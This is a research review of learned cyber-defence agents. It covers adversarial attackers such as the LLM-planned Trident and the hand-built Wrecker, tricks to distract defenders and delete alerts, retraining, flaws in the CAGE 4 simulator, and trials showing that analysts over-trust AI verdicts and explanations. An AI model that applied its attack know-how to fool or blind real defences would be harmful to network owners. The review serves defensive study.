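An explanation may show an analyst that a defender always reacts to a certain alert in the same way, but an intruder can discover this too by practising against a copy of the defender. The three views of autonomy first differ on how much this matters. Letting agents act at machine speed makes sense only if they still work against such an intruder, because nobody will check their actions in time. An owner who limits the agents in advance can accept a weaker defender, as long as the limits hold whatever the intruder does. People who want an analyst to approve every action expect intruders to fool the defender sometimes, and rely on the analyst to notice.

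In 2026, two groups of researchers took published CAGE 4 defenders and changed only the attacker. Both groups multiplied the defenders' losses.

### What Trident did to five defenders

Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues (2026), in *TRIDENT*, trained a language model to plan attacks on learned defenders in two simulators. The model, called the planner, has 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Training repeats the following loop:

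1. A summariser condenses the log of an earlier simulated intrusion.
2. The planner reads the summary and writes eight alternative strategies.
3. Another language model turns each strategy into a program.
4. Each program plays a full episode against the defender, and a scoring rule measures how far the intrusion got.
5. The training algorithm makes the planner more likely to write strategies that beat the average of the eight.

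The last step calculates each strategy's advantage by subtracting the group's average score from the strategy's score, then dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. If the eight strategies average 10 points with a standard deviation of 4, one that scores 16 has an advantage of (16 − 10) / 4 = 1.5.

Only the planner learns, and each program stays the same throughout an episode, so Trident adapts between intrusions but not during them. In CAGE 4 it is limited to the scripted attacker's actions, but it can change which machines the attacker prioritises, how often the attacker takes each action and how it interprets observations.

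The other simulator, CyberWheel, models a company network of 15 machines defended by a single agent. The table compares Trident with each simulator's scripted attacker and with an ordinary attacker trained by PPO.

| Defender | Scripted attacker | PPO attacker | Trident | Change from scripted attacker to Trident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP, retrained | −202.34 | −311.11 | −2,083.68 | Loss grew by 930% |
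| H-MARL Expert | −132.63 | −271.88 | −849.85 | Loss grew by 541% |
| HMARL4 | −940.87 | −314.52 | −2,241.72 | Loss grew by 138% |
| Independent PPO learners | −171.09 | −262.13 | −1,716.73 | Loss grew by 903% |
| CyberWheel's PPO defender | 4,574.59 | −66.35 | 35.70 | Reward fell by 99% |

(HMARL4 is another version of H-MARL. It lost far more to the scripted attacker than either version in Singh and colleagues' results.)

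Masukawa and colleagues report that Trident worsened the four CAGE 4 defenders' returns by 628% on average. Since CAGE 4 scores are penalties, this percentage describes how much a loss grew. For KEEP, the calculation is

(2,083.68 − 202.34) / 202.34 = 9.30

so KEEP lost 930% more than before, or about ten times as much. The average of the four percentages is 628%, which corresponds to about seven times the original loss.

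These percentages depend heavily on how much each defender was losing originally. HMARL4 lost an extra 1,301 points and H-MARL Expert an extra 717, but HMARL4 has the smaller percentage increase because its original loss was larger. Adding up the four losses before comparing them gives an increase of 376% instead of 628%. Rice and colleagues found that a team that does nothing loses about 6,593 points to the scripted attacker. KEEP lost less than a third of that, even against Trident.

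CyberWheel's scores can be positive, so the 99% there is an ordinary percentage fall, from 4,574.59 to 35.70. But the defender earns its reward by luring the attacker into decoys, and Trident learned to stop attacking a machine after repeated failures, which suggest it may be a decoy. An attacker that avoids decoys deprives the defender of reward even if it does little damage, so this result is weaker evidence of harm than the CAGE 4 scores. Masukawa and colleagues also had to penalise Trident for touching decoys, because without the penalty it attacked them repeatedly and both sides' rewards rose.

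A developer who tested defenders only with the PPO attacker could easily miss these weaknesses. That attacker trained for 4 million simulated steps, over three times as many as Trident, but increased the CAGE 4 losses by only 36% on average. The developer would have put KEEP's worst case at about −311 instead of −2,084. HMARL4 did better against the PPO attacker than against the script, so the PPO attacker was clearly not a best response.

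Trident did not find the best response either. In one of three runs, a variant without the step that repairs faulty programs lowered H-MARL Expert's score to −1,358, compared with −850 in the table.

Masukawa and colleagues trained a separate planner for each defender, using about 2,400 episodes per planner in CAGE 4. An attacker could not rehearse 2,400 intrusions on a company's live network without being noticed, so they would need a copy of the defender and a good simulator of the network. That is plausible for a state attacking a commercial product but less so for an ordinary criminal.

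### An attacker that needed no training

Keeping the defender secret may not help much, because Rice and colleagues did similar damage with an attacker they specified by hand. They wrote this attacker, Wrecker, in the format that Trident's planner uses, but without a language model or a search for better settings. Wrecker has the same actions as the scripted attacker, but it gains root access faster, spends more time on damage once it has root, and tends to return to machines it already controls.

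| Defender | Scripted attacker | Wrecker |
|---|---|---|
| KEEP | −187.32 | −1,115.65 |
| H-MARL Expert | −136.43 | −842.76 |

Against Wrecker, both defenders lost about six times as much as before. H-MARL Expert lost almost the same amount as it did against Trident, so a few numbers chosen by hand did about as much damage to it as 2,400 episodes of training. Trident did nearly twice as much damage to KEEP as Wrecker did, although Trident faced a retrained copy of KEEP. Wrecker was the same for both defenders, so an intruder could use it without a copy of either one.

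Rice and colleagues tested intermediate versions of the attacker. When it progressed as fast as Wrecker but still picked machines at random, KEEP lost 317 points. The loss rose to 539, 773 and 928 points as the attacker's preference for machines it already controlled increased to 16%, 32% and 48%, and reached 1,116 at Wrecker's 64%. Returning to those machines therefore accounted for about 86% of the extra loss.

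An invented example shows why that habit matters. Suppose the intruder knows of 20 machines and has root on one. The scripted attacker acts on that machine in 5% of its turns and does damage in half of those, or 2.5% of all turns. Wrecker acts on it in 64% of its turns and does damage in 95% of those, or 61% of all turns. A defender that is slow to evict an intruder therefore loses little in training but a great deal against Wrecker.

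Part of the increase would affect any defender, because Wrecker does more harm with each machine it takes. Rice and colleagues also tested a rule-based defender that always knows which machines the intruder holds and restores them. By their figures, it lost about 275 points to Wrecker, some 840 fewer than KEEP. No real defender has perfect information, and these tests don't show how much of that gap better training alone could close.

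KEEP can withstand unfamiliar scripted attackers. Rice and colleagues also ran it against eight other scripted attackers from Trident's collection, most of which concentrate on one part of the network. KEEP scored between −98.52 and −205.66, and did better against seven of the eight than against the official attacker. A developer who ran only these eight tests could conclude that KEEP copes well with new attackers, but would not know how it would perform against Wrecker.

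### Misleading a defender and falsifying its alerts

An intruder can exploit a defender's strategy even when every alert the defender receives is genuine. *The Art of Digital Deception* (Meijer, 2024), a master's thesis at the University of Edinburgh, demonstrated this on CAGE 2. Meijer drew on game research by Wang and colleagues, who beat a top Go program with a policy that played Go badly but had learned to trick that program.

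Meijer trained a defender against both of CAGE 2's scripted attackers, then froze it and trained an attacker against it for 2 million steps. The defender kept the scripted attackers from disrupting the main server in at least 99.7% of episodes, but it stopped the trained attacker in only 59.4%. When Meijer extended the episodes from 100 steps to 150, the rate fell to 49.4%, so some of the earlier successes came only because the attacker ran out of time. Meijer's defender was mediocre by competition standards, so stronger ones might have done better.

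The attacker had learned to distract the defender. To keep a machine it held in the enterprise zone, it went back to a user's machine and escalated its privileges there again. The resulting alert was genuine, but the defender was wrong to deal with the user's machine first, because this gave the attacker an extra step to advance towards the server.

In earlier training runs, Meijer often saw the two sides get stuck in a loop in which the attacker broke into a machine, the defender restored it, and the attacker broke in again. An intruder could use this to make the defender keep a machine offline. A limit set in advance, such as Silva's budget of 50 Restores per episode, would cap the disruption whatever the intruder had learned, but it would not remove the intruder.

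Falsified observations are a different problem, because the intruder changes the information that reaches the defender. In the earlier example, a genuine alert raised the probability of compromise from 2% to 27%, and the defender should have isolated the machine. If the intruder deletes the alert, the defender calculates the probability from silence instead:

(0.1 × 0.02) / (0.1 × 0.02 + 0.95 × 0.98) ≈ 0.2%

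If an attacker deletes alerts, the defender may wait when it should act, because waiting is the right choice given the alerts it received. Even the equilibrium strategy would make this mistake if it came from a simulator where alerts could not be deleted. To guard against this, an owner would have to protect the logs, compare independent sensors, or train the defender in a simulator that includes tampering.

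Meijer considers direct tampering unrealistic because the defender's observations come from logs and traffic data that the intruder cannot reach and the owner can verify. This is reasonable for a sensor elsewhere on the network, but less convincing for logs on a machine where the intruder has root and can usually edit or delete them. Trident and Wrecker, unlike C-MADF's Shadow-Jitter, did not falsify observations, so their results don't show how well learned defenders cope with tampering.

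### Whether retraining repairs the defence

In all these tests, the defenders had trained against scripted attackers and could not learn during the attack. The results are therefore strong evidence against training only on scripted attackers, but they do not show that adversarial training fails. Masukawa and colleagues draw a similar conclusion and want researchers to use attackers like Trident to train stronger defenders. Testing defenders that could not learn during the attack was still fair, because a company that buys a defender will probably run the same version until the vendor updates it.

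The clearest evidence that retraining can help comes from *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos, 2026). They gave CAGE 2's attacker two abilities that its defenders had never encountered. It could flood a machine with traffic or use a stealthy exploit that the defender's monitoring detects 10% of the time instead of 95%.

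Nobody knew how best to use these abilities, so the researchers first had to train an attacker. CAGE 2's ordinary reward gives an attacker little guidance on the way to the main server. They replaced it with a behaviour tree that rewards each stage of the intrusion:

1. If flooding is available, flood at least three machines to distract the defender.
2. Move from the users' zone to the enterprise zone.
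3. Move from there to the main server.
4. Keep disrupting the server.

Potteiger's earlier defender used a behaviour tree to choose its actions, but this tree only assigns rewards and indicates to the attacker's policy which stage it has reached.

The trained attacker beat CardiffUni's defender, the winner of CAGE 2, even without the new abilities. It disrupted the main server on 66% of time steps, whereas the two scripted attackers never did. CardiffUni had trained one policy for each script, and that design failed against a third attacker with the same actions. An attacker trained with CAGE 2's ordinary reward disrupted the server only 3% of the time, so a developer who relied on that test would have thought the defender nearly unbeatable.

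KEEP withstood the trained attacker until the attacker gained the new abilities. Potteiger and colleagues then retrained KEEP against a mix of the trained attacker and the two scripted ones. The table gives KEEP's average score against the trained attacker.

| Attacker's new abilities | KEEP before retraining | KEEP after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | −42.1 | −35.9 |
| Flooding | −392.4 | −21.3 |
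| Stealthy exploit | −757.5 | −55.2 |
| Both | −894.1 | −39.7 |

Retraining removed over 90% of the loss in each case where the attacker had a new ability. This is especially impressive for the stealthy exploit, because the retrained defender had far fewer alerts to work with. The defender also lost little of its old skill. It scored −14.9 and −16.8 against the two scripted attackers before retraining, and between −17.8 and −24.9 afterwards.

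However, Potteiger and colleagues tested the retrained defender against the same attacker it had trained against, and even an overfitted defender can do well in such a test. The study therefore shows that a developer can repair a known weakness, but not whether a new attacker would find another. One might, since Gleave and colleagues, whose work Meijer builds on, found in simulated robots that retraining protected an agent against a particular adversary, but that repeating the search could produce a new one.

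Rice and colleagues had much less success with retraining. They continued KEEP's training against Wrecker in three runs, and its average score improved by about 26, 72 and 109 points, compared with a loss of more than 1,100. Against a milder Wrecker with half the preference for machines it already controlled, one run gained 70 points and the other two lost 52 and 124. KEEP's released training program learns from only five of every 25 episodes it generates, which may have limited its improvement, as may the size of CAGE 4, which is much larger than CAGE 2. Even so, these runs show that extra training can fail to fix a weakness the developer already knows about.

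None of these retraining runs let both sides keep learning. Potteiger and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Kunz and colleagues that did. Its defenders, trained in the CyberBattleSim simulator, learned to reduce the attacker's progress significantly. Nguyen's self-play defenders, by contrast, mostly failed against the most damaging trained attacker.

### A test with new attackers

The direct test of adversarial training, as suggested earlier, is to train new attackers against both script-trained and co-trained defenders. To make the comparison fair, researchers would need to:

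1. Train several copies of each defender, and give both groups the same total number of simulated steps, including any steps that train the co-trained defenders' attackers.
2. Test every defender against the same kinds of new attacker, with the same amount of practice.
3. Record each defender's worst result, together with its score against the official scripted attacker.
4. Repeat the test with more practice for the attackers.

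Researchers would need several copies of the defender because training runs vary, as Rice and colleagues found when the same retraining helped KEEP in one run and hurt it in two others. They would also need several kinds of attacker, since a test with PPO alone would have missed most of the damage Trident did, and one using only learned attackers could miss an attacker as simple as Wrecker. The score against the official attacker would show how much ordinary performance the defender gives up for robustness.

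Suppose defenders trained against scripted attackers lose 1,500 points to new attackers. If the co-trained defenders lose only 300, adversarial training has protected them against unfamiliar attackers, whereas a loss of 1,400 would mean it has mostly taught them to beat the attackers they trained with.

The result may also depend on how long the attackers practise. Trident practised for 1.2 million steps in CAGE 4. If a co-trained defender lost 300 points after that much practice but 1,400 after ten times as much, adversarial training would only have delayed the intruder. The delay would still help a vendor that can retrain and distribute its defender before intruders finish practising against the old one.

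## What simulator scores show about real defence

Even if a defender withstood every new attacker in CAGE 4, it would have been tested only in a simulator. How much this matters depends on how much freedom its owner gives it. If the defender will act alone at machine speed, its score has to predict how it will behave on a real network. An owner who allows only a few reversible actions can start with a rough estimate of that behaviour and widen the limits later. An analyst who approves every action mainly needs to know how often the defender's proposals are wrong.

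In November 2026, Rice and colleagues published an audit of what a CAGE 4 score measures. They reran KEEP and H-MARL Expert, the two defenders whose code and trained networks are public, and recorded what the simulator did at every step. KEEP averaged −191.34 and H-MARL Expert −131.34, both within about two points of their published scores. The audit's criticisms therefore concern what people infer from the scores.

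### How much of a score is chance

KEEP's policy gives each action a probability and then draws one at random. If it gives restoring a machine a probability of 0.6 and analysing it 0.4, two runs on the same network against the same attacker can diverge at that step, and everything the attacker and the users do afterwards may differ too. CAGE 4's evaluation program fixes the random numbers that generate the network but not the ones the policy uses, so nobody can repeat a published score exactly.

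Rice and colleagues ran KEEP four times on the same 100 simulated networks and got averages of −183.51, −187.32, −196.09 and −198.44. They then separated two sources of variation between episodes. The policy's own draws had a standard deviation of 59.39 points, and differences between the generated networks had one of 21.03. The share of the variance that comes from the policy's draws is

59.39² / (59.39² + 21.03²) ≈ 88.9%

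A few wild episodes account for part of this, and without the five most variable ones the share falls to 72%.

The two sources together give a standard deviation of about 63 points per episode, so an average over 100 episodes has a standard error of about 6.3, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 9. If the competition's leading entries vary as much as KEEP does, the 4.65 points between first and second place could easily be luck. Luck is very unlikely to explain H-MARL Expert's lead of about 60 points over KEEP.

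KEEP's loss nearly tripled, from 187 points to 552, when the researchers made it always choose its likeliest action instead of choosing partly at random. An owner might still want this change, because a defender that always responds to the same observations in the same way is easier to explain. Training is also unpredictable. Three new copies of KEEP, trained with a repaired version of the public program, averaged −316.72, −218.71 and −189.97. A score therefore describes one trained network, and another network trained by the same method may do much worse.

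### Orders to a busy defender

Suppose the headquarters defender starts a five-step Restore on a file server at step 10, which keeps it busy until the end of step 14. At step 12 it receives an order to restore a second server. The simulator discards the order without an error message, records the defender as sleeping, and still deducts the one-point penalty for a Restore. If the order arrives at every step from 11 to 14, the team loses four points and the second server is still infected.

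CAGE 4's instructions tell agents to wait until an action is complete, and its maintainers describe the behaviour as intended. However, the observation described in those instructions does not show whether a defender is busy. KEEP and H-MARL Expert get this information from elsewhere in the simulator. When Rice and colleagues tested what happens without it, H-MARL Expert sent about 146 Restores per episode to busy defenders. Its score fell from −136.43 to −282.41, although the actions that took effect, and so the defence itself, were identical at every step of all 100 episodes.

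The discarded orders also affect an earlier result about explanations. Castro and colleagues collected 499 reasons that the language model gave for its orders. In one group of 101, the model wrote that it was still setting up a decoy but ordered an analysis anyway. About a fifth of the reasons were therefore for actions that probably never happened.

The charge matters even for defenders that wait their turn. It makes up 41.4% of KEEP's loss but only 27.3% of H-MARL Expert's, because KEEP orders about 77 Restores per episode and H-MARL Expert about 37. The two defenders are 51 points apart on the same 100 networks, and 40 of those points come from this charge. Without it, the gap would be about 11 points, little more than chance could produce. (Both defenders trained with the charge, though, and might have restored more often without it.)

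### A rule that was right more often and scored worse

Rice and colleagues also wrote a supervising rule with exact information about which machines the intruder holds. Whenever a defender has a compromised machine in its zone, the rule sends it a command to restore that machine. Otherwise KEEP chooses the action. The researchers ran the rule first with commands sent immediately, then with each command held until the defender was free.

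| | KEEP alone | Orders sent immediately | Orders held until the defender is free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders from the rule per episode | None | 401.8 | 74.3 |
| Completed Restores that hit a compromised machine | 45.6% | 65.2% | 65.2% |
| Average score | −187 | −520 | About −193 |

(The figure is 65.2% and not 100% because about a third of the completed Restores were KEEP's own choices.)

Both versions of the rule completed exactly the same actions in every episode. Their scores differ by 327 points because the simulator deducted points for about 327 orders that it then discarded. A reader who saw only the first two score columns might conclude that accurate recovery hurts a network, but most of the points the rule lost were for Restores that never ran.

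Even with its orders held, the rule did not clearly beat KEEP. It restored about 37 more machines per episode, which lost it 37 points, while the rest of its score improved by 31. If the penalty for a Restore were half a point, the rule would have finished about 13 points ahead, so the ranking depends on the penalty someone chose.

The accuracy figures also depend on what counts as a correct Restore. KEEP's figure is 45.6% if the intruder must have held the machine just before the Restore finished. It rises to 71.6% if the defender need only have had an alert about that machine since last cleaning it. Li and colleagues reported 61% for KEEP when they compared it with ACDZero, but did not specify what they counted as correct, so their comparison is hard to interpret.

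### What this means for human overrides

When a person overrides a busy defender in CAGE 4, the order can fail without an error. A supervisor might click Restore and move on, unaware that the intruder still controls the machine. Rice and colleagues measured how often such orders took effect, using a scripted supervisor that knew the true state of the network and waited at least 32 steps between orders to the same defender. Against their attacker Wrecker, 60.5% of the orders sent immediately to KEEP's defenders took effect, compared with 35.8% of those sent to H-MARL Expert's defenders, which were busy more of the time.

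Holding the supervisor's orders until the defender was free improved KEEP's score by 173 points and H-MARL Expert's by 316. The researchers had concluded that H-MARL Expert was much harder to direct because, with orders sent immediately, the supervisor recovered 14.0% of the extra loss that Wrecker caused it, compared with 48.7% for KEEP. Holding the orders changed that conclusion, raising the figures to 58.7% and 67.3%. Against the official attacker, the same supervisor had appeared to make H-MARL Expert 24 points worse, but with orders held the result was a gain of 3 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

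The obvious fix is for the simulator to visibly reject orders that arrive while a defender is busy, or to keep them until the defender is free. The researchers tried keeping the first order that arrived during a busy spell. For KEEP, this worked as well as making a new decision once the defender was free, but for H-MARL Expert it scored about 30 points worse, perhaps because some orders were out of date by the time they ran. No people took part in these tests. Any study that puts people in charge of CAGE 4's defenders will need to address the discarded orders first, or researchers may blame the supervisors for the simulator's behaviour.

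### How the reward changes what a defender learns

The penalty for Restore is one of many in a typical simulator. Most designers use a *dense* reward, which subtracts points at every step for each compromised machine and each penalised action. For example, if an infected laptop loses the defender 0.1 points a step and restoring it loses 1 point, then with eight steps left in the episode the defender should leave the laptop infected and lose only 0.8 points. A *sparse* reward might instead give the defender 1 point for each step on which no machine is compromised and nothing otherwise, in which case the defender should restore the laptop at once.

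Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, compared the two approaches. To avoid relying on either reward, they counted the largest number of machines compromised at any point during each step. If the attacker takes a third machine and the defender cleans it before the step ends, the simulator normally reports two compromised machines, but this measure counts three. The table gives averages from Yawning Titan, a simple simulator, on networks of 2 to 50 machines.

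| Reward at each step | Machines compromised |
|---|---|
| +1 if none is compromised | 2.69 |
| +1 if none is compromised, −1 if all are | 2.00 |
| −1 for each compromised machine | 6.29 |
| −1 for each compromised machine, plus charges for actions | 6.21 |
| −1 only if all are compromised | 10.29 |

The last reward fails because a defender that improves even slightly rarely loses the whole network, and then has almost nothing to learn from. Sparse rewards work here because each episode starts with a clean network, so the defender earns points from the beginning and can learn to protect them.

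The results were less clear in MiniCAGE, a faster version of CAGE 2. The defender trained with the first reward in the table allowed 1.29 compromised machines on average, compared with 1.41 for CAGE 2's standard reward, and the confidence intervals overlap. It used Restore less often, although nothing penalised it for restoring. The attacker gained privileged access in the most important zone 0.33 times per episode, compared with 8.12 under the standard reward. But the attacker disrupted the main server 0.28 times per episode instead of 0.03, and in the worst 5% of cases the defender allowed 3.11 compromised machines instead of 2.02. Bates and colleagues consider this policy better aligned with the goals of network security, but a company that depends on the main server could reasonably prefer the one trained with the standard reward.

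Most simulators let the attacker and the defender take turns. In one study, on a 50-machine network where the attacker always moved first, all 25 defenders trained with the first reward in the table learned the best possible policy and allowed 0.9 compromised machines on average. The researchers then trained and tested new defenders with a varying order, so that the attacker sometimes moved twice in a row. The average rose to 27 machines, more than half the network. Real intruders don't take turns with defenders, so near-perfect scores under a fixed order are weak evidence of real protection.

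### What a simulator should contain

Twenty-five specialists from universities, companies and government met online in November 2025 to discuss what makes a good training environment. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) turns their discussion into guidelines and divides the difference between simulators and real networks into two gaps.

The *virtualisation gap* is the difference between the simulated network, with its users and attackers, and the real one. If the simulated users do too little, for example, a defender may learn to block traffic that a real office needs. The *modelling gap* comes from how designers turn events on the network into observations, actions, time steps and rewards. Even a perfect copy of a company's network would train a poor defender if the defender's observations included a list of every compromised machine.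 The specialists call this information "magic" because no monitoring tool could supply it. Observations can also contain too little. A row of yes-or-no signals, for example, omits much of what an analyst could look up.

Hicks and colleagues recommend starting with a small problem and checking its behaviour against real software before adding detail. They also advise using attackers that vary and adapt, realistic background activity, and actions that take different lengths of time and can overlap. They recommend sparse rewards too, but the same researchers led both papers, so this is not independent support for the experiments above. The guidelines are expert opinion, and nobody has yet shown that following them produces defenders that do better on real networks.

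CAGE 4 already follows some of this advice, for example by making some actions take longer than others. Orders are discarded only because of this difference, so CAGE 2, where every action finishes in one step, could not have had the problem. Added realism can therefore introduce new errors, and designers need to check each new feature.

CyberWheel is the simulator in which Trident faced a defender that relied on decoys. Its developers first tried to extend CAGE 2's simulator but, according to Hicks and colleagues, gave up because of six problems, including a network layout that was hard to change, inadequate attackers and the lack of an emulator. An emulator runs real software on virtual machines, whereas a simulator only calculates what would happen. CyberWheel includes both a simulator and an emulator, and it builds the defender's observations from the output of existing detection tools.

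### From simulators to running machines

A policy trained in one simulator may not work even in another simulator. Saika, Du and Piplai (2026) tested this in *Crossing the Cyber Divide* with attackers trained in CyberWheel. They could not copy a policy across directly, because the same position in its list of inputs means different things in different simulators, so they wrote software that translates both simulators' observations and actions into shared stages of an intrusion, such as finding a service or exploiting it.

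With this translation, an attacker that won 99.1% of its episodes in CyberWheel won only 47.4% in NetSecGame, a fairly similar simulator. Random actions won 0.2% there, so much of the attacker's skill still carried over. In CyberBattleSim, which is less similar, the translated attacker won no episodes. It won all 20 test episodes after the researchers added a neural network that had learned to make the two simulators' observations resemble each other.

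Saika and colleagues also compared transferred attackers with one running on emulated machines, but they measured only how often each type of action appeared in winning runs. Two attackers can scan and exploit equally often and still differ in whether their exploits work. The full emulation results are still to come, and none of these tests involved a defender.

The developers of CybORG, the simulator behind the CAGE challenges, moved policies from simulation to a matching emulator. *FOE-Dreamer* (Du and Kiekintveld, 2026) cites a 66% success rate in that test. On real machines, logins are slow, commands can partly fail, and services depend on one another in ways a simulator may leave out.

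The best direct evidence about defenders comes from a Swedish study, *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained defenders in a simulator and then ran them on 37 virtual machines with real Windows and Linux software. An automated attacker had two hours to reach its goals while scripted users kept working. The defenders could switch a machine off or cut it off from other parts of the network. The researchers compared them with a hand-written rule and with five people experienced in analysing logs.

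One of the learned defenders consistently had a lower combined cost from the attack and the disruption than the rule did, and it kept the attacker from completing its attack. The rule also blocked the attacker effectively, but it acted on every alert and took many machines offline unnecessarily. The five people had the lowest costs because they were better at recognising false alarms.

This test is good evidence that skills learned in a simulator can survive on real software. It also supports giving people a role, at least when an attack unfolds over two hours. It does little to confirm or refute the case for machine speed, which rests on attacks that do serious damage within minutes. Nyberg and colleagues conclude that such defenders need much more work before they are of practical use. A valuable next step would be to rank a dozen defenders in the simulator and again on the virtual machines.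 If the two rankings agreed, a simulator score would at least help a buyer choose between products.

The UK's defence research programme built a series of increasingly realistic environments, aiming to train a defender in the PrimAITE simulator and move it to PalisAIDE, which uses virtual machines and physical hardware. Hicks and colleagues cite a report that this transfer had some success but took a great deal of engineering. Frazer-Nash, a consultancy that funded the research on the defence ministry's behalf and took part in it, described another trial in 2024, in which a learned defender protected a test rig of sensors, a robot, servers and laptops from a real attack, with actions comparable to a human defender's. The published examples cover only three stages of an attack and include no success rate, so they show that such a defender can run on physical equipment but not how reliable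 it is.

### Why researchers still need simulators

The strongest argument for simulators is that the alternatives are worse. Nobody can train a policy on live intrusions, because an untrained defender would damage a working network and real intruders turn up too rarely for it to learn from them. Emulators remove the danger but are slow. Du and Kiekintveld trained a defender directly on eight emulated machines, where each step takes five seconds. ACDZero needed about 30,000 episodes of 500 steps to learn CAGE 4. At five seconds a step, that would take nearly two and a half years on one copy of the network.

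Du and Kiekintveld reduced the training time to three days. Their defender learns a model of the network from experience and practises mostly inside that model, so it needs far fewer real steps. It lost about half as much as two standard value-based methods given the same computing power. But it still depends on a kind of simulator, which it learns for itself. The network's attackers and users were also all scripted, although the paper calls the network "operational".

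Simulators also let researchers check a defender's decisions. The audit of CAGE 4 relied on replaying the same 100 networks with one detail changed, and on knowing which machines the intruder held. On a company's network, nobody can rerun a past intrusion with the Restore action left out. Poor results in a simulator are also informative, because a defender that fails when the simulated attacker moves twice in a row is not ready for a real attacker.

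As of November 2026, Rice and colleagues knew of no case in which good simulator results had led to use in production. There may be exceptions, because companies and armed forces do not publish everything they run, but buyers have no public record of real-world performance to consult.

An owner could start by running a defender on a working network without letting it act. Analysts would compare its proposals with what their own investigations found. After a few months, the owner would know roughly how often the defender would have isolated a clean machine on that network, which no simulator can establish. The trial would not show whether the defender's proposed actions would have stopped an intruder, because it would not have carried them out.

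## Whether explanations make people better supervisors

Letting a defender propose actions but not take them is useful only if analysts can tell its good proposals from its bad ones. Analysts need the same skill when an agent with fixed limits escalates a case, and they need it most if they must approve every action. Analysts who approve any proposal that comes with a convincing reason would slow the defence down without making it safer.

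### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

Israelsen and Ahmed (2018), in *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right*, define trust as a willingness to depend on someone or something after considering its characteristics. Reliance is the behaviour of depending on it. An analyst who approves a defender's isolation without checking the logs is relying on the defender, but she may be doing so because she trusts it or because there are forty more alerts in the queue. Israelsen and Ahmed cite an experiment in which feedback about a system's performance raised the trust people reported, but their behaviour did not match. Israelsen and Ahmed therefore want designers to try to influence behaviour, which researchers can observe directly.

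Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A test has to measure both, because an analyst who approves everything or rejects everything would score perfectly on one of them.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two resulting errors. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for example by approving a Restore on a clean server. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. An approval step can prevent only errors of commission, because a defender that overlooks an intruder proposes nothing for the analyst to reject.

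Alert fatigue makes both errors more likely. *Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025) cites an average of 3,832 alerts a day per security operations centre, 62% of which staff ignore. At one minute each, the alerts would take 64 hours of work a day. False alarms also lead people to dismiss warnings, so the same analyst may rely too little on a noisy detector and too much on a fluent explanation.

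### The drone-alert experiment

*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, August 2026) is the most direct test of explanations and reliance in intrusion detection. The researchers divided 57 people into three equal groups, and everyone reviewed the same 20 alerts from a classifier that detects attacks on drones. They chose 14 alerts that the classifier got right and six that it got wrong, including both high-confidence mistakes and low-confidence correct answers so that nobody could simply follow the confidence score.

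The control group received the classifier's verdict without an explanation. A second group had a dashboard with feature attributions, counterfactuals, charts of each input's general effect, and a tool for changing inputs to see what happened. The third group could question a language model, which answered in plain English using the same evidence. Participants gave one judgement before using their interface and another afterwards, so the researchers could see who changed their minds.

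| Average result | No explanation | Dashboard | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final judgement agreed with the classifier | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Corrected a wrong judgement when the classifier was right | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Kept a correct judgement when the classifier was wrong | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Accuracy | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.71 |

Both kinds of explanation improved accuracy, but a person who accepted every verdict without reading anything would have scored 14 out of 20, or 0.70. On average, the dashboard group beat that score by less than one alert and the conversation group by a fifth of an alert. With 19 people in each group, either margin could be due to chance.

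The averages also show where the improvement came from. If each judgement was simply to accept or reject the verdict, then for the control group

right verdicts accepted + wrong verdicts accepted = 0.74 × 20 = 14.8

right verdicts accepted + (6 − wrong verdicts accepted) = 0.62 × 20 = 12.4

By this calculation, the control group agreed with 10.6 of the 14 right verdicts and 4.2 of the six wrong ones. The dashboard and conversation groups each agreed with 13.0 of the right verdicts, and with 4.2 and 4.8 of the wrong ones respectively. Explanations therefore helped mainly by making people agree with the classifier more often, which improved their results because the classifier was usually right. Neither group with explanations rejected more wrong verdicts than the control group did.

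The dashboard group abandoned correct judgements more often than the control group. Its total may have stayed level because some people later rejected a wrong verdict they had first accepted, or because the group began with more correct judgements.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that fluent answers made the advice easier to accept without checking. The fall from 0.57 to 0.11 is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap between 0.29 for the dashboard and 0.11 for the conversation could be, given how much individuals varied. The problem was hard to detect from participants' trust ratings, which were 4.23 for the conversation and 4.20 for the dashboard.

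The participants had experience with AI but were not necessarily security operators. They reviewed alerts after the event, and the system was a classifier rather than an agent that takes actions. An operator who can see a machine go offline may be more careful, or may have less time to be careful. The classifier was designed to be wrong 30% of the time, and people may become less vigilant when mistakes are rarer.

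### Professional analysts and a phishing agent

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports a Microsoft trial that randomly assigned 167 working security analysts to three groups. Each group sorted 25 reported emails into malicious and harmless. The first group worked without AI. The second saw an AI agent's verdicts and brief reasons, with the emails it judged malicious at the front of the queue. The third saw the emails in the same order as the second but did not know that an agent had chosen it.

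The agent had made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono planted two errors in each queue. One was a harmless email labelled malicious, and the other was an attack labelled harmless, with a suitable but false justification.

| | Analysts without AI | Analysts shown verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Missed an attack the agent wrongly called harmless | 17% | 46% |
| Misjudged a harmless email the agent called malicious | 48% | 54% |
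| Correctly cleared emails the agent rightly called harmless | 65% | 86% |

Bono concludes that analysts did not automatically accept the agent's "malicious" verdicts, since the difference between 48% and 54% could be due to chance. They did defer to its "harmless" verdicts, although Bono had told them that about one in 20 of those was wrong. Because this group saw verdicts and reasons together, the trial cannot show whether the verdicts or the reasons made analysts defer.

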